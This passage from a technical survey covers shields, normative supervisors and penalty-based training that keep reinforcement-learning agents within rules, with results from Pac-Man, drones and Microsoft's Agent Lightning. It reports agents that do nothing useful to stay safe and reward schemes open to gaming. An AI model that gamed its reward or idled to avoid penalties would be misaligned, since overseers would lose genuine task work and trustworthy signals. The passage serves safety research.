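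Batzorig and colleagues tested the filter on four simulated agents that crossed a shared space to reach their goals. Near-collisions fell from 18.7% of time steps to 2.4%, and task completion fell from 96.4% to 91.5%. A near-collision is clearly defined by a minimum distance, so the test does not show how well the method handles less clearly defined concerns such as fairness or privacy.

### One step of the normative supervisor

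The normative supervisor sits in the same place as a preemptive shield, but it reasons about the rules afresh at every step instead of looking up a table. In the position above, one step goes as follows:

1. The game reports that Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is at (2, 4). It also lists the possible actions, leaving out moves into walls. Suppose that all five are possible.
2. A translator turns the positions into facts and range rules for the theorem prover, SPINdle, and combines them with the norm base.
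3. SPINdle proves, as in the earlier example, that Pac-Man must not go north and must not stop.
4. The translator reads these conclusions and removes the forbidden actions from the list. If SPINdle had proved that one action was obligatory, only that action would remain.
5. The policy receives "west, east, south" and picks the one with the highest Q-value, which is west.

The supervisor changes nothing if the action the policy ranks highest is on the list. If the list is empty after the fourth step, the supervisor passes along the "lesser evil", the actions that break the fewest rules, and saves a report of the situation.

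### The Pac-Man tests

Neufeld and colleagues published their first results in 2021, from six tests of 100 games each. They used a "hungry" policy that ate ghosts and a "safe" policy that avoided them.

| Rules in force | Policy | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game (blue / orange) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Safe | 88% | 1189.4 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| None | Hungry | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
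| Eat no ghosts | Safe | 89% | 1193.39 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Eat no ghosts | Hungry | 92% | 1211.67 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | Hungry | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, and stay out of places where they could trap Pac-Man | Hungry | 87% | 1336.2 | 0.00 / 0.88 |

Under the supervisor, the hungry policy ate no ghosts and won 92% of its games, compared with 87% without the supervisor. With only 100 games in each test, that difference could easily be chance, so the tests do not show that the supervisor helps the agent win. They do suggest that it did not make the agent noticeably worse at clearing the maze. The average score fell by about 292 points. The policy had been earning 340 points a game by eating an average of 1.7 ghosts, and the extra wins made up about 50 of those points.

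The perfect record did not last. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, repeated the tests with 1000 games each and an agent that had trained for 250 games instead of 100. These are the results for the hungry policy:

| Rules in force | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 1.74 |
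| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts, and do not enter the power pellets' cells | 13.9% | 28.36 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, and stay out of the areas around the power pellets | 0% | −174.95 | 0 |

The supervisor prevented about 97% of the ghost-eating, leaving about 43 ghosts eaten in 1000 games. Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man can run out of permitted actions in only two kinds of position: trapped between two scared ghosts in a corridor or corner, or in a dead end with a scared ghost at the only exit. In the saved reports, almost all violations were of the first kind. The supervisor detects this trap only once Pac-Man is between the ghosts, when it is too late to escape, as with the car 2 cells from the cliff.

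A designer can prevent this by forbidding the power pellets. Pac-Man then ate no ghosts, but he won only 13.9% of his games, although he does not need the power pellets to win. Neufeld and colleagues give two reasons. The forbidden cells created new dead ends, where normal ghosts caught him. The policy also kept choosing moves towards the power pellets, because its training had not taught it that they were forbidden. The supervisor removed these moves each time, and when the next-best action was to stand still, Pac-Man could remain stuck until the ghosts moved or ate him.

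The rule in the last row of the table makes the task impossible, because the forbidden areas contain ordinary food pellets that Pac-Man must eat to clear the maze. The supervisor still enforced the rule, and Pac-Man lost every game. A designer would want some rules enforced even when the agent fails its task, but the overlay cannot distinguish those rules from badly drafted ones.

Neufeld and colleagues compare the supervisor with an agent that had learned the ban from demonstrations. That agent performed about the same as the supervisor, eating 0.03 ghosts per game over 100 games and averaging 1268.5 points. The supervisor's advantage is therefore its readable, editable rules, not better compliance in this game.

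They also tested a rule that depends on the past. Pac-Man had to avoid eating ghosts, but after eating one he was free to eat others. Once he had eaten a ghost, the supervisor stored that fact and passed it to the prover at every later step. In 1000 games he broke the ban 55 times and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues think the points from the permitted ghosts influenced what the agent learned, so that it got into more positions where it could not avoid eating a ghost.

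Pac-Man is an easy test for a supervisor. There are at most five actions and two ghosts, the supervisor gets exact positions from the game, and the people who wrote the rules knew how the game worked. But the rules didn't cover the case where Pac-Man and a normal ghost enter a power pellet's cell at the same time. The game makes the ghost scared before it checks for a collision, so Pac-Man eats it. The supervisor had permitted the move because the ghost was not yet scared when it checked. A hospital robot would face many more situations that its rules don't cover.

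### Computing time and size

In the 2022 tests, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97 milliseconds, to check a position on an ordinary laptop. In the rare positions with no permitted action, finding the lesser evil took another 45.6 milliseconds on average. A game running at 60 frames a second has about 17 milliseconds per frame, so the typical check would fit but the slowest would not. The set of facts and rules rarely exceeded 50, and Neufeld and colleagues expect the approach to struggle in applications that must process large amounts of data very quickly.

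Shields do their slow computation in advance, so they are fast at run time. But changing the rules means computing the shield again, whereas the supervisor can apply a new rule at the next step. Computing in advance also limits how large the environment can be. According to Könighofer and colleagues, current methods can handle models with billions of states, though real applications may need far more.

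Shielding has seen little practical use in reinforcement learning. Pranger and Könighofer blame a lack of convenient software and the expertise needed to build the models. Their tool, TempestPy, lets users add a shield to standard training software with a few lines of Python. It stores every state of the model separately, which restricts it to small environments. TempestPy generates the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, but someone has to write one for other environments.

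## What can a hard constraint guarantee?

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that if the model behind their shield is correct and the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe, the agent never reaches a bad state, whatever policy it runs. They also proved that, under the same conditions, the shield never interferes with a policy that would have stayed safe anyway.

Both guarantees come from the winning region. Inside it, the shield can always allow at least one action, and it blocks only actions that could lead out of the region.

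This reasoning fails when some risk is unavoidable. If every action carries a small chance of disaster, the winning region is empty and the shield can't permit any action. Even where zero risk is possible, requiring it can rule out nearly every action. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, tested a classical shield on an agent in a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without the shield, the agent had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The shield prevented every fall but allowed only 2% of the agent's choices.

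The alternative is probabilistic safety, which sets a limit on the total probability of reaching a bad state during a run. With a limit of 10%, a policy is safe if it reaches a bad state in at most one run in ten on average.

### How small risks add up

Let m(s) be the minimal risk in state s, meaning the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of a single action a is the probability of reaching a bad state if the agent takes a and then behaves as safely as possible:

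risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · m(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

A δ-shield compares the two. It allows action a if

δ · risk(s, a) ≤ m(s)

and otherwise substitutes an action with minimal risk. The designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the minimal risk.

This example, adapted from Heck and colleagues, shows the problem. A robot makes a delivery in three stages. In each of the first two, it can go slowly at no risk or quickly with a 10% chance of crashing. The last stage always carries a 10% chance. The limit on crash risk for the whole trip is 20%.

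The minimum crash risk is 10% from every stage, because a robot that goes slowly can crash only in the last one. Going quickly in stage one has a risk of 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%, and a δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows risks up to 20%. The calculation is the same in stage two, so the shield allows going quickly again. But a robot that goes quickly both times crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. This exceeds 20% because each check calculates the risk as if the robot will go slowly from then on, and the second check leaves out the risk the robot has already taken.

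To stay within the limit, the robot may go quickly in stage two only if it went slowly in stage one. The right decision depends on the history, but a δ-shield uses only the current state.

The δ-shield's test doesn't use the 20% limit. If the minimal risk equals the limit, δ = 0.5 still allows an action with twice that risk. If the minimal risk is zero, the shield blocks every risky action, even in an environment where no policy could exceed the limit. An additive version, which allows a fixed amount of risk above the minimum, avoids the second problem but not the first.

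The shields in TempestPy, the tool by Pranger and Könighofer, compare each action's risk with a fixed threshold. In their example, the shield allows an action if the chance of reaching a bad state within 15 steps is at most 5%. When no action qualifies, the shield permits the least risky ones. The threshold limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. In the delivery example, a threshold of 20% would also let the robot go quickly twice.

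### Why no shield can do both

The obvious remedy is a shield that keeps track of history. Heck and colleagues prove that even this cannot restore both classical guarantees.

Their proof uses a tiny environment. The agent starts in a hallway and ends up in the left room or the right room, with a 50% chance of each. Each room offers a safe action and a risky action that leads to disaster with certainty. The limit is 0.5. There are four ways to act:

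| In the left room | In the right room | Chance of disaster | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

A shield that never interferes with a safe policy must allow the risky action in the left room, because of the second row, and in the right room, because of the third. It therefore also allows the policy in the fourth row, which fails every time.

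A better calculation would not help, because the shield needs information that a single run does not contain. The agent visits one room per run, so when it proposes the risky action on the left, the shield cannot determine what the same policy would have done on the right. Blocking the action interferes with the policy in the second row, while allowing it on both sides lets the policy in the fourth row through.

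Heck and colleagues prove this for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. For example, an agent under a 10% limit could enter each room with a probability of 10% and otherwise finish safely. Its total risk would be 10% with one risky room and 20% with two. The conflict disappears at a limit of zero, because a single risky choice already exceeds it.

### Choosing which guarantee to weaken

Since both guarantees together are impossible, Heck and colleagues propose shields that each weaken one of them.

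The pessimistic shield keeps the safety guarantee by assuming the most dangerous behaviour possible on every path the agent didn't take. Suppose the delivery robot tosses a coin to decide its speed in stage one. If it then always goes quickly, its total risk is 23.05%, so the shield blocks the coin toss. If the robot instead chooses to go slowly in stage one, its total risk is at most 19%, so the shield lets it go quickly in stage two. No policy can exceed the limit under this shield, but the shield also blocks a safe policy whenever its choices so far are consistent with an unsafe one. In the two rooms, it blocks both risky actions. In the experiments, it allowed almost exactly the same choices as a classical shield, so tolerating some risk gave the agent almost no extra freedom.

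The optimistic shield keeps the other guarantee, that it never disturbs a safe policy. It assumes the safest possible behaviour on every path not taken. Under this assumption, the robot's coin toss has a total risk of only 14.5%, so the shield allows it. In the two rooms, the shield allows both risky actions, so it doesn't block the policy that always fails. The shield guarantees only a weak form of safety, in which the choices in each run are consistent with some safe policy.

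An optimistic shield can provide very little protection. In one test with a 1% limit, a simulated drone that chose its actions at random still reached a bad state in about 78% of runs, and the shield blocked almost nothing. The shield weights each risky choice by the probability of the path that led to it, and a random policy spreads over so many paths that no single one is probable enough to use up the allowance.

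Saturated shields are a compromise. A shield is saturated if it is safe and allowing any other policy would make it unsafe. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another only on the right. A third allows it with a probability of at most 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right, which also comes to 0.5 overall. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof gives no method for computing one. There are usually many saturated shields, and each blocks different safe policies.

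They can compute an approximation from logged histories. The procedure starts with the classical shield and goes through a log of what the agent wanted to do in each situation. For each entry, it works out the worst that any policy could do if the shield also allowed that choice. If the result is within the limit, the procedure adds the choice to the shield, and otherwise it skips it. The shield stays safe throughout and moves towards a saturated one as the log grows. The order of the log matters because if the risky action in the left room comes first, the shield allows it and must then reject the one in the right room.

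The same procedure can run while the agent works, as long as the shield changes only between runs. Changing it during a run is unsafe, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own. If a policy is risky in both rooms, the shield would allow the left room in runs that go left and the right room in runs that go right, and the policy would fail every time.

The following results are for two simulated drone deliveries with a limit of 20%, using a policy trained without regard to safety:

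| Shield | Smaller map: chance of a bad state | Smaller map: choices allowed | Larger map: chance of a bad state | Larger map: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | all | 91.2% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 16.0% |
| Additive δ-shield | 24.0% | all | 13.9% | 91.5% |
| Optimistic | 24.2% | all | 58.6% | 96.7% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% | 20.0% | 74.3% |
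| Updated between runs | 16.0% | 53.8% | 19.7% | 73.3% |

The additive δ-shield performed very well on the larger map but had no effect on the smaller one. The two shields built from the agent's own behaviour met the limit on both maps and allowed three to five times as many choices as the classical shield.

The extra computation is modest. On the smaller map, the self-updating shield handled about 700 checks a second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and no shield needed more than 500 megabytes of memory. The logs held a million steps, but about 40,000 were usually enough to get nearly all the benefit.

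Poor generalisation is a more serious drawback. A shield built from logs extends permission only to situations like those in the log. For the drone that moved at random on the smaller map, a shield built from a million steps of logs allowed no more freedom than the classical shield, probably because the drone's histories rarely repeat. Heck and colleagues also tried shields that ignore history, which did better than the shields with memory in a power-management task but gained little or nothing in most of the drone tests.

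### Making the policy divide its own risk

The impossibility proof covers shields that receive only the history and the proposed action. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the shield also receives risk budgets from the policy. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the limit, and with each action the policy assigns a budget to every state that might come next. The shield accepts the assignment if the probability-weighted average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget. No state may receive less than its minimal risk.

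In the hallway, the budget is 0.5. A policy that is risky on the left assigns a budget of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. A policy that is risky on the right does the reverse. A policy that is risky in both rooms would need a budget of 1 for each, which the shield rejects. The shield can allow each safe policy because the room budgets are set before the agent enters either room.

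Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every policy that follows the budgets is safe and that no safe policy has to give up any reward. This is consistent with Heck and colleagues' result because the policy now supplies the missing information. But the policy must learn to budget as well as act, and an existing policy that only outputs actions cannot use the shield as it is.

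In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) avoid this by giving each step its own risk allowance, with the total no higher than the limit. They train a second policy, the backup, whose only goal is to avoid bad states. The main policy may act if the risk of its action, with the backup in control afterwards, stays below the allowance for that step. Otherwise the backup acts. This works with any main policy, but it can be very strict. A limit of 1% spread evenly over 1000 steps allows each action a risk of 0.001%. They therefore also describe a scheme that starts with the full limit and deducts only the immediate risk of each step.

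They compared their method with ProbShield, an earlier shield that also divides risk among the possible next states. Both methods were given the true probabilities. Their method, which is simpler, earned more reward in all four test environments. In a small Pac-Man game that required 99% safety, it reached 99.7% and ProbShield reached 99.3%. Their method fell slightly short in a media-streaming task, with 95.1% safety against a required 96%, and ProbShield did so in a grid world, with 98.5% against a required 99%. Both shortfalls are within the reported margins of error.

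### When nobody knows the model

So far, we have assumed that the shield uses the correct probabilities. In practice someone has to estimate them, and a shield built on a wrong estimate guarantees nothing about the real environment.

If a move led to a crash in 50 of 1000 trials, the estimated crash probability is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.7% to 6.5%. The robust shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues uses such intervals and always calculates with the probabilities within them that are worst for the agent. Because all the intervals have to be right at once, each must be wider than in this example. Samples also cannot show that an outcome is impossible. After 1000 trials without a crash, the interval still extends to about 0.4%. The designer therefore has to know in advance which outcomes can occur, or assume that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability.

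The tests covered a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With few samples, shields built from simple estimates often broke the safety requirement, while the robust shields met it. With too few samples, however, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement, as happened in a slippery version of Pac-Man. Rewards started low and approached those of a shield with full knowledge as the number of samples grew.

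The experimental evidence for safety is weaker than the proof. Each safety measurement came from 15 test games, averaged over three training runs, and that is too few games to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. The intervals have an overall confidence of 95%, so there is up to a one-in-twenty chance that the true probabilities lie outside them and the guarantee doesn't hold. The method also needs a simulator that can try every action in every state.

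The version of RECREG that estimates probabilities as it goes needs a great deal of experience for its formal guarantee to hold. The agent must try every action in every state a number of times proportional to (H/ε)², where H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead and ε is the tolerated error. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1%, this factor alone is 400 million. The shield may work with much less data, but experiments would have to show that.

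*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a shield for robots with continuous movements. The shield uses a learned statistical model of the robot's dynamics that gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Before each action, it predicts what would happen if the policy acted once and a simple backup controller then took over. It draws a region around each predicted position that almost certainly contains the true one. The action goes ahead only if all these regions are safe and the last one lies in an area where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely.

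By the end of training, the shield kept the agent safe in every evaluation run on all ten tasks. Some violations occurred early in training because the learned model was still inaccurate. The method assumes that engineers already have a working backup controller and know the area in which it is reliable, so the dynamics are not entirely unknown.

A shield can also start out strict and allow more as measurements come in. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a train whose controller doesn't know exactly how the brakes respond to commands. At 40 metres per second, a train known to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more could need up to 1600 metres to stop. If measurements show that it brakes at 0.8 m/s² or more, 1000 metres are enough, and the shield can let it accelerate for longer. Feng and colleagues require that new knowledge only widen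 what the shield allows, so a state it has treated as safe never becomes unsafe after an update. An expert has to write the model and prove it safe beforehand, with the unknown quantities left as variables.

### Safe but unable to finish

None of these guarantees ensures that the agent will accomplish anything. Goodall and Belardinelli tested their shield for continuous movements on ten tasks, including Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed upright for the full 1000 steps and collected the maximum reward for not falling. The backup controller could hold it up only in a small area around its resting position, and the shield could not verify any action that would take the robot outside that area. A perfect safety record can therefore mean that the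 policy never controlled the agent, so safety results should include the share of blocked actions.

*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents shields that forbid bad states and also block any action after which the environment could make one of the agent's goals impossible. These shields don't force the agent to pursue its goals, so it could still put a goal off forever.

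Their specifications list what the environment is assumed to do and what the agent must do under those assumptions. For example, a pump in a mine must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it could cause an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no valid action.

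When the software detects such a broken assumption, it pauses the agent and weakens the assumption to fit what happened. It then checks whether the agent can still meet all its obligations, and if not, it weakens those too. Here the repaired rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane. A further goal, that high water must always be cleared eventually, was impossible if methane could stay forever, so Georgescu and colleagues had to add the assumption that a methane-free period of two steps always comes at some point. The check exposed this assumption, which a hand-written controller could have left hidden.

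The agents trained under the original assumptions and were then tested in an environment that violated those assumptions. In the mine, an agent with a fixed shield for both rules always succeeded in training but never in the test, while the agent with the self-repairing shield succeeded every time and earned about the same reward. In the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The fixed shield, designed for the slower rate, failed in every test game. The self-repairing shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen by dropping some goals of reaching divers, but the score fell to about a quarter of its training level.

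The repair happens after the assumption has failed, so it cannot undo harm from that first failure. The success rates also refer to the weakened rules, not the original ones. In the mine, the software weakened the rules so that the pump may stay off while the water rises. Allowing pumping despite the methane would also have removed the contradiction, but it could have blown up the mine. Georgescu and colleagues keep the changes in readable form, so a person can check whether the software weakened the right rule.

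## Should violations also be punished during training?

The shields and supervisors described so far change what the agent does but not what its policy proposes. An overlay can also turn its verdicts into training penalties, so that the policy itself learns to propose permitted actions.

Some researchers, including Alshiekh and colleagues, see little need to punish violations during training, because a shield can stay on during training and afterwards. Miller (2026), in *Controlled Agentic AI Systems*, also corrects forbidden actions. A fixed function approves the proposed action, replaces it with the nearest permitted one or, if there is none, falls back on a safe default such as stopping. In Miller's simulations, replacing actions worked better than approval alone. Miller also measures how far the executed action is from the proposed one. If that distance stays large, the agent is still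 proposing forbidden actions.

### Putting a price on violations

A penalised reward subtracts a fixed amount for each violation:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, the cost c is 1 if the action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. Leaving discounting aside, an agent trained on r′ ranks ways of playing by their average score minus λ times their average number of violations.

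Suppose Pac-Man has three ways to play. He can hunt ghosts, eat one only when dodging it would be dangerous, or never eat one. With invented scores, the comparison looks like this:

| Way of playing | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game | Result with λ = 100 | Result with λ = 300 | Result with λ = 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt ghosts | 1600 | 1.7 | 1430 | 1090 | 580 |
| Eat only when dodging is dangerous | 1300 | 0.2 | 1280 | 1240 | 1180 |
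| Never eat ghosts | 1200 | 0 | 1200 | 1200 | 1200 |

With a penalty of 100, hunting earns the most reward and the rule has no effect. With a penalty of 300, the second way of playing earns the most, so Pac-Man still eats a ghost every five games. Full compliance earns the most only when the penalty is above 500. The designer cannot work out this threshold directly from the scoring rules, because it depends on how the best ways of playing compare.

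A constrained Markov decision process reverses the procedure. The designer sets a limit d on the expected cost, and the algorithm looks for the right price:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Write J_r(π) for the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) for its expected cost. The standard approach combines the two with a Lagrange multiplier, which plays the same role as λ above:

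min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and adjusting λ, with a small step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d))

The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. In the example, with a limit of 0.1 ghosts per game, the penalty balances at λ = 500, where the second and third ways of playing have equal scores after the penalty is subtracted. The best solution uses each in half the games, which gives an average of 0.1 ghosts and a score of 1250 per game.

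The limit applies to the average, so this agent still eats a ghost in some games. If the limit is zero, each violation increases λ, which can never decrease because the cost is never negative.

In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) class penalties and constrained optimisation as soft constraints. Unlike a shield, neither needs a model of the environment, but the agent has to break the rules to learn about them. Krasowski and colleagues therefore see the potential of soft constraints in settings where unsafe actions do no major damage.

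### Letting a theorem prover decide when to punish

The cost function c still has to identify violations, which is easy for a single ban but harder for a norm base with definitions and exceptions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses the normative supervisor for this. During training, the supervisor does not block actions. After each action, it uses the theorem prover to check whether the norms forbid that action in the current state. If they do, the agent receives a penalty p; otherwise it receives zero.

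The agent learns two sets of Q-values, one for the game score and one for the penalties. Neufeld compares two ways of choosing an action from them:

- Weighting adds the penalty Q-value, multiplied by a weight w, to the score Q-value, and takes the action with the highest total.
- Ranking first keeps only the actions with the best penalty Q-value. Among these, it takes the one with the best score Q-value.

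Neufeld proves that the size of p does not affect which policies count as compliant. Doubling p doubles the total penalty of every policy and leaves their order unchanged. But the weighting method, unlike ranking, still needs a large enough weight. A penalty of 1 with a weight of 300 has the same effect as a penalty of 300 with a weight of 1, and the example above shows that this can be too low. Neufeld relies on an earlier proof that a large enough weight exists whenever a compliant policy does, and on an existing algorithm for finding it.

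The first tests used a small maze of 5 × 3 cells with one ghost and one power pellet. The norm base required Pac-Man to be "benevolent" and defined eating the ghost as a breach of benevolence. After 9000 training games, weighting and ranking had produced the same policy. A second set of tests used the larger maze with two ghosts, where the agent estimated Q-values from a few features of the position. Each test covered 1000 games:

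| Trained on | Supervisor during the test | Small maze: games won | Small maze: ghosts eaten per game | Large maze: games won | Large maze: ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Off | 68.5% | 0.851 | 90.8% | 1.669 |
| Score and penalties | Off | 82.0% | 0.142 | 91.9% | 0.034 |
| Score only | On | 46.6% | 0 | 91.1% | 0.043 |
| Score and penalties | On | 86.3% | 0.001 | 90.4% | 0.021 |

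With penalties alone, Pac-Man ate 142 ghosts in 1000 games in the small maze. With the supervisor also switched on, he ate only one, so he could have avoided nearly all of them. The supervisor alone prevented every violation, but the average score fell from 442 points to 25. The policy had learned to play a game in which eating the ghost was allowed, and it played badly when it could not do so. Neufeld compares this to a car that plans a route through private property and has to turn back at the gate. If the ban had been included in the planning, the car could have taken another route from the start.

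In the large maze, the supervisor alone did no such harm, and the results were much closer. Neufeld considers training more effective than supervision there because the trained agent learns to avoid some of the traps between two scared ghosts. However, the difference between 34 and 43 ghosts in 1000 games could be chance. The combination did best in both mazes.

Neufeld reports large-maze results only for the weighting method. With ranking, Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not break the rule. This is probably because estimated Q-values are almost never exactly equal, so ranking settles nearly every choice on tiny differences in expected penalties, without regard to the score.

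The penalty is also the same for every violation, however serious. Normative restraining bolts, a related method, give each norm its own penalty.

### What to tell the learner when the overlay replaces its action

In these experiments, Pac-Man carried out the forbidden moves during training and paid for them. If the overlay blocks such moves during training as well, the learning algorithm needs a decision about which action to credit. Suppose the policy proposes north, the overlay sends Pac-Man west instead, and he eats a pellet there, for a reward of 10 − 1 = 9. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options, shown here with a penalty of 50:

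| Option | What the algorithm learns from |
|---|---|
| Credit the proposed action | north earned 9 |
| Credit the proposed action, with a penalty | north earned −41 |
| Credit the executed action | west earned 9 |
| Both | north earned −41, and west earned 9 |

The first option gives north the wrong Q-value, as noted earlier, but the error matters only if someone removes the overlay. As long as the overlay always turns north into west, the value is correct.

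Crediting the executed action avoids this error, but it does not suit every algorithm. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, but on-policy methods assume that it produced the data. They learn incorrectly if the overlay chose an action that the policy would rarely pick. Krasowski and colleagues therefore recommend crediting the executed action only with off-policy methods, and using the penalty option where possible.

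Blocking also reduces the penalty needed. Without blocking, the penalty must outweigh everything the agent gains from eating ghosts. If the overlay blocks a move north, the agent receives only what the replacement action earns, minus the penalty. Proposing the best permitted action earns at least as much as the replacement and avoids the penalty. In principle, any penalty above zero is then enough, provided that the overlay catches the violation.

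If the overlay removes north from the list before the policy chooses, training doesn't need a penalty. The Q-learning update uses the best Q-value in the next state, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that with a mask it should consider only the actions permitted there. In the earlier example, north had a Q-value of 310 and west, the best permitted move, had 240. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step, the move leading to this position is worth −1 + 0.9 × 310 = 278 if the update counts north, and 215 if it doesn't. A policy trained without counting north learns that chasing the ghost isn't worthwhile, but it learns nothing about north itself because it never tries that move.

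### How blocking changes exploration and the policy gradient

How an overlay replaces actions also determines what the agent can try. If a robot's steering angle must not exceed 20 degrees and its policy currently proposes angles scattered around 30, projection turns almost all of them into exactly 20, so the agent gathers a lot of experience at the limit and little elsewhere. Replacing each forbidden angle with a random permitted one spreads the experience over the whole permitted range, but makes less use of what the policy has already learned. The version of masking that Krasowski and colleagues propose for continuous actions rescales the policy's full range of angles to fit the permitted range, without changing how the policy explores.

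Projection also hides information from the learner, because it can turn different requests into the same action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. In the earlier robot arm example, two motors may use at most 10 units of power together. Requests for 7 and 5, 8 and 6, or 9 and 7 units all become 6 and 4, so they earn the same reward. Many algorithms for continuous actions rely on the policy gradient, adjusting the policy in the direction that increases the estimated return. The return is flat between these three requests, so the gradient does not move the policy towards the permitted range.

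The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action:

r′ = r − w‖a − a′‖²

The three requests now cost 2w, 8w and 18w, and the gradient points towards the permitted range again.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with projection. The learner can treat the projection as part of the environment and observe only the results, or the training software can build it into the policy and calculate its effect on the gradient. They proved that, under mild assumptions, both methods have the same best possible return. They trained agents on a pendulum, a simulated drone, a building's energy system and a navigation task with obstacles.

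The projection can be part of the policy or part of the environment, and for one common type of algorithm the two versions are identical. For TD3, an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, the environment version did clearly better on three of the four tasks, and some runs of the policy version never converged. The gradient towards the permitted range is always exactly zero in the policy version, while errors in the learner's estimates can leave a usable gradient in the environment version. With added penalties, the policy version matched or beat the environment version on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

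Penalties did not always help. On the pendulum, large penalties made the TD3 agent in the environment version considerably worse. In the navigation task, they slightly lowered the results of the algorithm for which the two versions are identical. The shortest safe route in that task runs close to the obstacles, so the best actions lie near the limit.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

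Krasowski and colleagues tested all three methods with five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated drone that had to hold its position. They ran each combination ten times. None of the protected agents left the safe region, while the unprotected ones still left it after training had levelled off.

On the drone, replacement with a random safe action earned the most reward on average and needed fewer corrections than projection. Masking's intervention rate measures how much of the action space remains open, so it is not directly comparable with the figures for replacement and projection.

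Penalizing violations gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections for both replacement and projection. It even beat the average of the unprotected agents, and a simple constant penalty was enough. Crediting the executed action helped with projection but hurt with replacement, most clearly for PPO, an on-policy algorithm. A random replacement can be far from anything the policy would have done, whereas projection changes the action as little as possible.

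These results come from tasks in which staying safe largely coincides with doing well, since a drone that holds its position is also safe. In Pac-Man, the rule conflicts with the score. Krasowski and colleagues warn that in other environments a penalty may need careful tuning, or may fail because the agent finds a way to earn reward without doing what the designer intended.

### Microsoft's training software

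Agent Lightning, part of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, applies the penalty approach to agents that carry out tasks such as writing database commands, where a rule might forbid deleting a table. Microsoft's design record *ADR-0024* explains that the developers did not want to rely on run-time enforcement alone. The method works with any algorithm that learns from a single reward number.

The draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent Lightning Fast-Path* (2025), sets default penalties of 100 points for a critical violation, 50 for high severity, 10 for medium and 1 for low. For each rollout, meaning one attempt at a task, the reward is

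task reward − penalties + 5 if there were no violations

The software then limits the result to between −100 and 100. By default, the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Under the default settings, an agent that fails its task without breaking a rule earns 5 points, one that succeeds without a violation earns 6, and one that succeeds with a single minor violation earns 0. An agent can therefore earn most of the reward by avoiding violations, even if it does nothing useful. The lower limit on the reward also weakens the deterrent, because a successful rollout with one critical violation already earns −99 and a second critical violation lowers that by only 1 point.

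An alternative mode multiplies the task reward by 0.5 after any violation. This penalizes violations only when the task reward is positive. If a custom reward function returns −20, a violation raises the result to −10, while a clean rollout gets −15.

A second component, a training environment with many steps per episode, by default ends the episode after a critical violation. Ending early can reduce the total reward more than the penalty does. Under the default settings, each clean and successful step earns 10.9 points, and an episode lasts up to 100 steps. An agent that commits a critical violation halfway through loses 100 points in penalties and up to 545 points in future rewards. A separate option, off by default, halts a rollout whenever the rules block an action, whatever the severity.

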